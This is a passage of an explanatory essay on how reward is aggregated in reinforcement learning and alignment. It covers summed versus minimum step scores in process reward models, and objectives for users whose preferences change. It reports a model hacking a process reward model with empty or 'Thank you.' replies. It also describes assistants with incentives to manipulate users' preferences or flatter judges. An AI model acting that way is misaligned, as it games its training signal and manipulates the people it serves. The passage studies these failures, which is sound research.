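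All three models still add up rewards. Marklund and Van Roy assume as an axiom that some reward function expresses the person's preferences over endless trajectories, and they mention Koopmans's work as a source of more basic axioms. If people care about the peak or the ending of a trajectory, a better account of their beliefs will not fix the model.

### When the score covers a whole answer

Suppose people judge by regret, but the designer fits summed rewards anyway. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) argues that the algorithm then learns the advantage of each move, which is 0 for the best move in a state and negative for the others. A machine that treats exact advantages as rewards still finds the right policy, whatever the discount factor, because the most it can collect at any step is 0, which it gets by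 making the best move.

Adding up estimated advantages is riskier. If errors give a loop of moves a positive total, a machine that adds up the advantages without discounting can gain by repeating the loop. Knox and colleagues recommend taking the move with the highest advantage in each state, which involves no sum.

Developers commonly train language models with a reward model that scores an entire response, according to *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025). The response is then a single event with a single reward, so the designer assumes nothing about how the response's value depends on its sentences.

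The problem also arises when a conversation has several turns. Knox and colleagues point out that the developers of ChatGPT and similar systems learned a reward for a sequential task, then trained the model as if each reply ended the task. This amounts to setting γ to 0, so the model isn't penalized for a reply that scores well but spoils the rest of the conversation. This does less harm if people consider where a reply is leading when they compare answers, because the learned score is then closer to an advantage and the value of γ matters less.

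Comparisons can also depend on earlier comparisons. Lambert notes in *The Nature of Preferences* that people who judge many examples in a row may shift their preferences as they go, while the model treats each judgement as independent.

### Adding up steps of reasoning

A single score for a long solution gives a language model little information about which steps were wrong. Some developers therefore score each step with a second model, called a process reward model, and must decide how to combine the scores. Suppose one solution has five steps that score 0.6 each and another has three that score 0.9 each. The first has the higher sum (3.0 against 2.7), but the second has the higher minimum (0.9 against 0.6).

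Adding up the rewards for each step favours longer solutions and lets several good steps make up for a false one, which seems wrong for a proof. Suppose two proofs begin with the same false step, and then one continues well and the other badly. If we care only about whether a proof is valid, we are indifferent between them, though we would prefer the good continuation on its own. Such preferences violate stationarity, just as the climber's do, but here the score is the minimum reward instead of the maximum.

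Developers already picked the best of many finished solutions by comparing their lowest step scores, but training still used the sum. Cheng and colleagues noticed this mismatch and changed training to use the minimum too. In their method, every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score as its return, and later steps get 0. To do this, they multiply each score r by a weight proportional to e^(−r/T), with T = 0.1 and weights that add up to 1, and then sum the results. For scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, the worst step gets 99.8 per cent of the weight and the total is about 0.201. The return is still a sum, but each term depends on the scores of all the other steps.

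They trained three small language models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. These are the average scores on five benchmarks for one of them, Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training signal | Average score |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 39.5 |
| Step scores, summed | About 30 by training step 80 |
| Correctness of final answers | 48.3 |
| Step scores, minimum | 49.3 |
| Step scores, minimum, plus correctness for a tenth of the problems | 53.3 |

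Training with the sum collapsed at step 25. In an example from Cheng and colleagues, the model scored well on its opening steps, where it thought about how to approach the problem, but made errors in some of the steps where it tried to solve it. The sum made the opening steps more likely and the faulty ones less likely, which teaches the model to think about problems without solving them. The minimum made every step less likely, especially the first incorrect one.

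The last method beat training on final answers by 5 points, but most of that lead comes from one benchmark, AMC23, where it scored 82.5 instead of 60.0. The gap between the sum and the minimum is much larger and does not depend on a single benchmark.

The minimum also had a problem when Cheng and colleagues used only step scores. At training step 270, the model began to exploit the process reward model with replies such as "Thank you." or nothing at all. These replies received high scores because the process reward model judges each step without information about whether anything will follow. Checking the final answers for a tenth of the problems greatly reduced this exploitation. A designer who requires every step to be sound must therefore also require the solution to reach an answer.

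### Planning without a sum

A designer who gives up the sum may still be able to use the usual planning algorithms, which work backwards from the value of the tail. *Recursive Reward Aggregation* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the rule "add the reward to the discounted value of the tail" with other rules for updating a summary of the tail. For the minimum, the summary is the lowest reward in the tail. For the mean, it is the tail's length n and total s, and a new reward r at the front changes them to n + 1 and s + r. The five-step solution ends with n = 5 and s = 3.0, for a mean of 0.6. The variance needs a third number, the sum of the squared rewards.

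This resembles Koopmans's recursive utility, except that several numbers can summarize the tail instead of one. Tang and colleagues change neither the rewards nor the state. In a simulated landing task, the discounted sum produced a smooth descent, the minimum produced a cautious one, and the discounted maximum led to aggressive thrusting and more crashes. When they subtracted the variance from the sum, the lander stayed in the air until the mission ended. Landing brings a large positive reward and crashing a large negative one. Both increase the variance, so the lander learned to avoid them.

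They also trained a system to divide money among 11 stock-market sectors to maximize the Sharpe ratio, the average return divided by the standard deviation of returns. Over five runs each, the ratio in the test period averaged 1.12, against 0.48 and 0.29 for two methods that approximate it or convert it into step-by-step rewards. The standard deviations across runs were 0.92, 0.79 and 1.22, so with this few runs the advantage could be partly luck.

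Planning backwards can fail even when the summary of rewards can be updated step by step. Suppose an agent first gets a reward of 0, then chooses between one reward of 5 and three rewards of 4. At the time of the choice, the single 5 has the higher mean. Over the whole sequence, however, choosing the 4s gives the higher mean, 3 rather than 2.5. Tang and colleagues define an optimal policy as one that is best from every state, so this problem has no optimal policy if we compare policies by their means.

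The mean causes this trouble because it violates stationarity in a way that reverses preferences. The minimum, like the climber's rule, never reverses a preference, so a tail that is best on its own is still at least as good as any other after a shared beginning. A designer can therefore replace the sum with the minimum in a predictable environment and still plan backwards.

Even a simple rule such as taking the highest reward is harder to apply when rewards are random. Suppose an agent gets 5 now and has an even chance of 0 or 10 later. The expected maximum is (5 + 10)/2 = 7.5, but the maximum of the expected rewards is only 5. This problem doesn't arise with sums, because the expected sum always equals the sum of the expected rewards. Tang and colleagues note that an early method for maximising the highest reward confused the expected maximum with the maximum of the expected rewards, and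 they leave much of the theory for random environments to future work. Their approach also excludes rules such as the median, which no summary of fixed size can track exactly.

### Goals with different discount factors

A designer may be confident that each of several goals is a discounted sum and still go wrong by adding them together. In *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, Pitis gives the example of an agent that can work or play each day. Play has a reward of 0.5 and a discount factor of 0.5, since its pleasure is mostly immediate. Work has a reward of 0.3 and a discount factor of 0.9. The agent values a plan by adding its value for play to its value for work:

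| Plan | Value for play | Value for work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play every day | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Work every day | 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Play today, then work every day | 0.50 | 2.70 | 3.20 |
| Play for two days, then work every day | 0.75 | 2.43 | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and start work tomorrow. Tomorrow the agent faces the same table, so it plays again. It postpones work forever and so follows the worst of the four plans.

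Each goal on its own gives stationary preferences, but their total does not. Starting now, one day of play before work beats immediate work by 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.2. If both plans start a day later, the gain in play halves to 0.25 but the loss in work shrinks only to 0.27, so immediate work is better by 0.02. Like Ana, the agent applies the same non-stationary rule again each day, so it cannot keep to its plan.

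Pitis proves that no choice of fixed weights solves this problem. He requires the ranking for each goal, and the combined ranking, to satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions and dynamic consistency. Two options that rank equally under every goal must also rank equally in the combined ranking, a condition called Pareto indifference. Each goal must be able to affect the combined ranking, and the method must work whatever the goals are. No combined ranking that ignores history meets all these requirements.

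The main step uses a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. It implies that the combined value must be a weighted sum of the separate values, w1V1 + w2V2, with weights that are the same everywhere. When we put a shared first event in front of a tail, the part of the combined value that depends on the tail becomes

w1γ1V1 + w2γ2V2.

For the agent to rank tails as it did before, w1γ1V1 + w2γ2V2 must equal γ(w1V1 + w2V2) for a single γ. If V1 and V2 can vary independently, that requires γ1 = γ2 = γ. A designer can therefore add the rewards of goals that share a discount factor, but a household robot that serves a patient person and an impatient one can't simply add up their rewards.

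Pitis's remedy is to let the weights depend on history. After each step, the designer multiplies each goal's weight by that goal's own discount factor. After the first day, play has a weight of 0.5 and work has 0.9. Playing again before starting work is worth 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 2.7 = 2.68, and starting work now is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, so the agent starts work as planned.

We can also write this as an ordinary sum with γ = 0.9. The reward for work stays at 0.3, while the reward for play starts at 0.5 and falls to about 0.28 on the second day and 0.15 on the third. This is a form of state augmentation that needs only one extra number per goal.

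The remedy makes the agent consistent by having it follow its first-day preferences on all later days. Pitis doubts that this is fair over long periods, especially if preferences change. One of his compromises is to reset the weights periodically. With a reset every 31 days, the agent plays for one day and works for thirty. By its first-day preferences, this schedule is worth at least 3.08, which is still better than working every day, and the agent plays again after each reset.

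### Tests before choosing a sum

A designer can look for these problems by asking people to rank a few pairs of sequences. Each sequence should run until the task is over, or both sequences in a pair should end in the same state, so that different beliefs about the future don't affect the answers. It also helps to repeat questions and use options that differ clearly. Under the choice formula, a person picks the better of two options only 55 per cent of the time when the options' totals differ by 0.2, so one surprising answer is weak evidence of a problem.

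A designer can test whether a sum fits by asking people to rank the same two continuations after different first events. For solutions to a mathematics problem, the first event could be a sound step in one question and a false step in the other. If people prefer one continuation after the sound step but are indifferent after the false one, taking the minimum reward may fit better than adding the rewards up. If the ranking reverses, as it does for the diner who likes variety, the state probably needs to record something about the first event.

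The designer can also shift the dates by putting the same number of uneventful days before both sequences. Under a discounted sum with γ above 0, the ranking stays the same. The agent that combines work and play fails this test when just one day is added. If people's rankings change, the designer should check whether the people's goal combines several concerns with different discount factors.

Reordering the events gives another prediction. If two neighbouring events a and b change places, the total with a first exceeds the total with b first by an amount proportional to

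(1 − γ)[r(a) − r(b)].

Adding up rewards with γ below 1 implies that people want the better event first, whatever happens before or after. With γ = 1, it implies that they don't care about the order. Someone who would rather visit friends than an irritating aunt, but wants to see the aunt first, doesn't fit either form. A cook who must boil the water before adding the pasta can still fit either form, because the environment rules out the other order.

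Someone can pass all three tests and still have preferences that don't fit a sum of rewards. One example is the agent whose multiplier rises with each payment. Its preferences are stationary and it always wants the larger payment first, but it prefers 2 then 0 to 1 then 1 only when little follows. To detect this, the designer also has to vary the shared ending and ask whether people would still make the same trade-off between the first two events. If their answer depends on how well things go afterwards, a multiplier that varies between events may fit their preferences when a single discount factor does not.

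## What should a system optimise if a person's preferences change?

A designer who asks people to rank sequences learns what they prefer on the day she asks. Their answers may be different months later, possibly in part because of the machine she built. Stationarity restricts only the ranking a person has at one moment, so it allows such changes, despite Russell's complaint that it leaves no room for them.

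A person's tastes can change while her ranking of whole weeks stays the same. Someone who eats apples from Monday may be bored with them by Saturday and want an orange, yet on both days she ranks five days of apples and a weekend of oranges above seven days of apples. One utility function covers both days, and a designer can write it as a sum of rewards by including the fruit she has recently eaten in the state. But she may not foresee her boredom. If she wrongly says on Friday that she will want apples tomorrow, a machine that relies on her word will buy the wrong fruit, so it should also learn from her choices over several weeks.

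*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives a harder example. Alice has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and order her fast food. Her ranking of whole futures has changed. The assistant can't work out what to do from a record of her meals, because the earlier and later Alice disagree about the same complete future.

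### Ten steps with and without influence

Suppose a person will get either A or B at each of ten steps. She values A at 1 and B at 0. Before the first step, a machine can change her preferences so that she values A at 0 and B at 3. The machine will give her B at every step if it changes her preferences and A at every step if it doesn't.

| Preferences that set the rewards | Total with influence | Total without influence |
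|---|---|---|
| Those she has at each step | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| Her original ones | 10 × 0 = 0 | 10 × 1 = 10 |
| The ones that influence would give her | 10 × 3 = 30 | 10 × 0 = 0 |

Every total in the table is an ordinary sum of rewards, and each of her two rankings is stationary. Influence gives the higher total in the first and third rows and the lower total in the second. Discounting doesn't help us choose between the rows, since it shrinks both totals in a row by the same proportion.

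In the first row, influence can be worthwhile even if it is slow. If it takes k steps, during which she gets nothing she values, the total is 3(10 − k), which exceeds 10 when k is at most 6. Over a hundred steps, the machine could spend 66 changing her mind and still achieve a higher total than if it had left her preferences alone.

The first row also relies on comparing a 3 from one set of preferences with a 1 from another. Since the unit of each scale is arbitrary, we could describe her later preferences just as well by valuing B at 0.5 instead of 3. Influence would then be worth 5 and leaving her alone would be worth 10. To justify the 30, we need a further reason to think she gains more from B after the change than she gained from A before it. Carroll and colleagues point out that philosophers and economists dispute whether such comparisons between a person's earlier and later selves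 make sense.

### A reward function that can change

Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process to cover such cases. In their model, the person is always in some "cognitive state" θ, which includes anything about her that affects how she evaluates events, such as her values, beliefs and moods. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ(s, a, s′), for a move from state s to state s′ after action a. The machine's action affects both the next state and the next θ, with probabilities

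T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a).

In this model, R_θ is the reward function that the best available reward-learning method would infer for the person at that moment. If the method can't distinguish boredom with apples from a deeper change in preferences, the model treats both as changes in the reward function.

A policy may be best according to one θ and bad according to another. Carroll and colleagues call a problem normatively ambiguous if no policy is best according to every θ that the person could reach. In their main example, a machine can turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist by showing him conspiracy theories. At first, he gives a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being shown the theories. Once he believes them, he gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being shown more. If he sees none for a while, he returns to his original state.

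Suppose the machine scores each step by the preferences Bob has at that step. Over two steps, showing him the theories scores −100 + 100 = 0, and leaving him alone scores 20. Over three steps, showing him the theories scores 100, and leaving him alone scores 30. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases with two reward functions, no randomness and a change that cannot be undone. If the person's average reward can be higher after the change than without it, this scoring favours the change whenever the machine plans far enough ahead.

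They compare eight objectives:

| Objective | Preferences that count | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Those the person has at each step | The machine gains by making her easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | Those she has at the end | Her earlier objections count for nothing, so influencing Bob is worthwhile even in a single step |
| Initial reward | Those she has at the start | The machine may keep her from changing her mind, or make her later self miserable |
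| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had at each step without the machine | The machine can't help her improve on that course, and may still influence her |
| Constrained real-time reward | Those she has at each step, if they develop as they would have without the machine | The machine may be able to do little or nothing |
| Myopic reward | Those she has now, looking only one step ahead | Some influence pays off at once, and the machine can't plan |
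| Privileged reward | One set that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose it, and pursuing it can lead the person away from it |
| ParetoUD | All those she could come to have | Doing nothing may be the only acceptable policy |

Optimising a person's initial reward can still lead a machine to change their preferences, even though it gains nothing from changing the standard by which it is judged. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, and his assistant could motivate him to become one. But once he lives as a poet, he hates it and gives every step a reward of −10. His initial preferences still favour pushing him into poetry and keeping him there, so the assistant changes his preferences as a side effect of satisfying the old ones.

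Planning only one step ahead isn't reliable either. It rules out manipulation that takes several steps, but some influence works immediately. Clickbait, for example, gets a click now but makes the user trust the recommendations less later. A recommender system that looks further ahead can take that loss into account, which was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons, but looking further ahead can also make slow manipulation worthwhile.

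ParetoUD is the most cautious of the eight. A policy qualifies only if it scores at least as well as doing nothing under every reward function the person could reach. Among those policies, the machine must choose one that it can't improve under some reward functions without making it worse under others. In Bob's case, only inaction qualifies. The rule can also reject a policy because of preferences that the person might have only if the machine manipulated her. A lesson in checking sources could fail because Bob would object to it if he were a conspiracy theorist.

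Carroll and colleagues argue that developers already use some of these objectives without stating them. A recommender system that adds up clicks resembles the real-time reward, because the user clicks on what she wants at that moment. Training language models on people's judgements of finished answers is closer to the final reward. This training rewards a model for winning over its judges by any means, including flattery. Developers who learn a reward model once and use it to train a chatbot for long conversations approximate the initial reward. A therapy chatbot trained this way might keep encouraging unhealthy thoughts that its user endorsed at the start but would otherwise have come to question. These comparisons all depend on simplifying assumptions about how the systems work.

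### Why a fuller state is not enough

The usual remedy is to add θ to the state, so that one reward function covers every condition the person might be in. The designer must still decide which number to enter for showing Bob a conspiracy theory after he has come to believe in such theories. She can choose the real-time reward by entering his current evaluation, 100, or the initial reward by entering his original evaluation, −100.

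She could still turn any way of scoring histories into a sum of rewards by recording the whole history in the state, but she would first have to decide how to score them.

No general formula based on rewards alone can decide whether an AI personal trainer should nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. While tired, she gives a reward of 10 to being left alone and −100 to being nudged. Once energised, she gives −100 to being left alone and 100 to being nudged. These rewards are identical to Bob's, and the two problems have the same mathematical structure, so any such formula must treat Diana and Bob the same way. Yet many people would want the machine to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone.

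These examples use invented numbers and only a few states, so they show that each objective can fail but not how often it would. The model assumes that the designer knows every reward function and exactly how the machine's actions would change it, so the failures don't come from ignorance.

### Russell on influence

Russell, a co-author of that paper, had already described the incentive to influence people in *Human Compatible*. Social media algorithms choose items to maximise the chance of a click. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better by changing users so that their clicks become easier to predict than by just learning what they like, and that people with more extreme political views tend to be more predictable. He lists the resurgence of fascism among the consequences. This is a much larger claim than the one about incentives, and it depends on how much the algorithms actually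 changed people's views.

Russell proposes that a machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain about them, and that it should learn about them from what people do. These preferences cover everything a person might care about, however far in the future. Noema's *Human-Compatible AI* describes the task as predicting "which life that person would prefer". This works well for the apple eater, who has one ranking of lives in which her tastes vary. It works less well for Alice, who would prefer one life on the first day and another later. A machine that is unsure can ask her, but her answer will depend on when it asks. It could also get Bob's permission to show him conspiracy theories by asking after it has already shown him some.

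Russell expects governments to prohibit designs that consistently manipulate preferences. But he also calls for a cultural movement to reshape people's preferences towards autonomy and ability, because he thinks people may become so dependent on machines that they stop learning how to run their own civilisation. He describes this movement as "human preference engineering on a global scale", and suggests we might need superintelligent machines to help with it. We can accept both the prohibition and the movement only if we can tell manipulation from acceptable ways of changing what people want.

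### Which changes should count?

Whether to respect a change in preferences might depend on why it happened. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) considers people whose moral judgements change over time. A designer could follow their latest judgements, their earlier ones or some combination. If the later answers reflect more careful thought, the designer has good reason to follow them. If people have stopped considering all the information in front of them, the designer has reason to keep the earlier answers. The designer therefore has to know why the answers changed, which may not be clear from the answers alone.

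Measuring satisfaction doesn't reveal whether the system influenced a person's preferences either. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that a system can score well on satisfying expressed preferences either by respecting people's agency or by shaping what they want. In the ten-step example, someone who came to like B through her own experience and someone whom the machine influenced would both report a reward of 3 per step.

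Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, accept that when preferences change through learning, a system can partly solve the problem by aiming at what a person would want if she were better informed or had thought for longer. But people also change in ways that don't make them better informed. Someone may practise an art form to come to appreciate it, drift away from an old interest, or lower her hopes to fit an oppressive situation. A system could combine the preferences of her past, present and future selves, but someone would have to choose the weights. Tan and colleagues add that combining preferences this way treats a person as a collection of separate moments and ignores what makes her one person.

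Tan and colleagues also identify a problem with adding up rewards when the goal can change. Suppose an assistant gets a reward of 1 per step for following instruction A and 3 per step for following instruction B. If it adds up these rewards across instructions, it has an incentive to persuade its user to ask for B. Tan and colleagues suggest an assistant that compares two histories only if the same instructions apply at the same times in both. It would still prefer following A well to following A badly. But it would not rank ten steps under A against ten steps under B, so it would have no reason to steer the user towards either. Its preferences would therefore be incomplete. They say it isn't yet clear how to build such preferences into large systems.

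Tan and colleagues propose that an assistant that helps with many parts of someone's life should aim to be a good assistant, rather than to satisfy her preferences. A good assistant would recognise that it may not know what she wants, and would help her make difficult choices without pretending to know which option is best. It would let her values change through exploration and reflection, without manipulating them or holding them fixed. Developers could train assistants on people's judgements about what good assistance looks like. Aiming at good assistance gives the assistant a reason to treat Bob and Diana differently, which a formula based on their rewards can't provide. But people would still have to agree on when a nudge is help and when it is manipulation, and Tan and colleagues leave those standards for society to decide.

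### Several people over time

A machine that serves a group may be able to satisfy different people at different times. Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith (2024) call this temporal pluralism in *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time*. They warn that a machine may have an incentive to make people's preferences less diverse, because a group whose members want similar things is easier to satisfy.

Their example is an assistant that books restaurants for five friends. After every ten dinners, we count how often each friend has had her preferred kind of food so far. At the end, we multiply all the counts together.

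With just two friends, one of whom likes Italian food and the other Thai, twenty dinners could go like this:

| Schedule | Counts after ten dinners | Counts after twenty | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate every night | 5 and 5 | 10 and 10 | 2,500 |
| Ten Italian dinners, then ten Thai | 10 and 0 | 10 and 10 | 0 |

If we counted only at the end, both schedules would score 10 × 10 = 100. The extra count penalises the assistant for making one friend wait. Klassen and colleagues describe this as treating each friend at each counting date as a separate individual. They note that one could instead combine each friend's scores over time before combining scores across friends. To follow such a rule, the assistant needs to remember some of what has happened, for example with a reward machine or another record in its state.

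We could apply the same multiplication to one person's original and later preferences. In the ten-step example, suppose she gets A for n steps and B for the rest. The total is n under her original preferences and 3(10 − n) under the preferences that influence would produce. The product, 3n(10 − n), is highest at n = 5. Unlike the first row of the earlier table, this answer doesn't depend on whether we value B at 3 or 0.5, because changing the unit multiplies every product by the same amount. But it gives half the steps to preferences she may never have unless the machine influences her, so the designer still has to decide whether those preferences should count at all.
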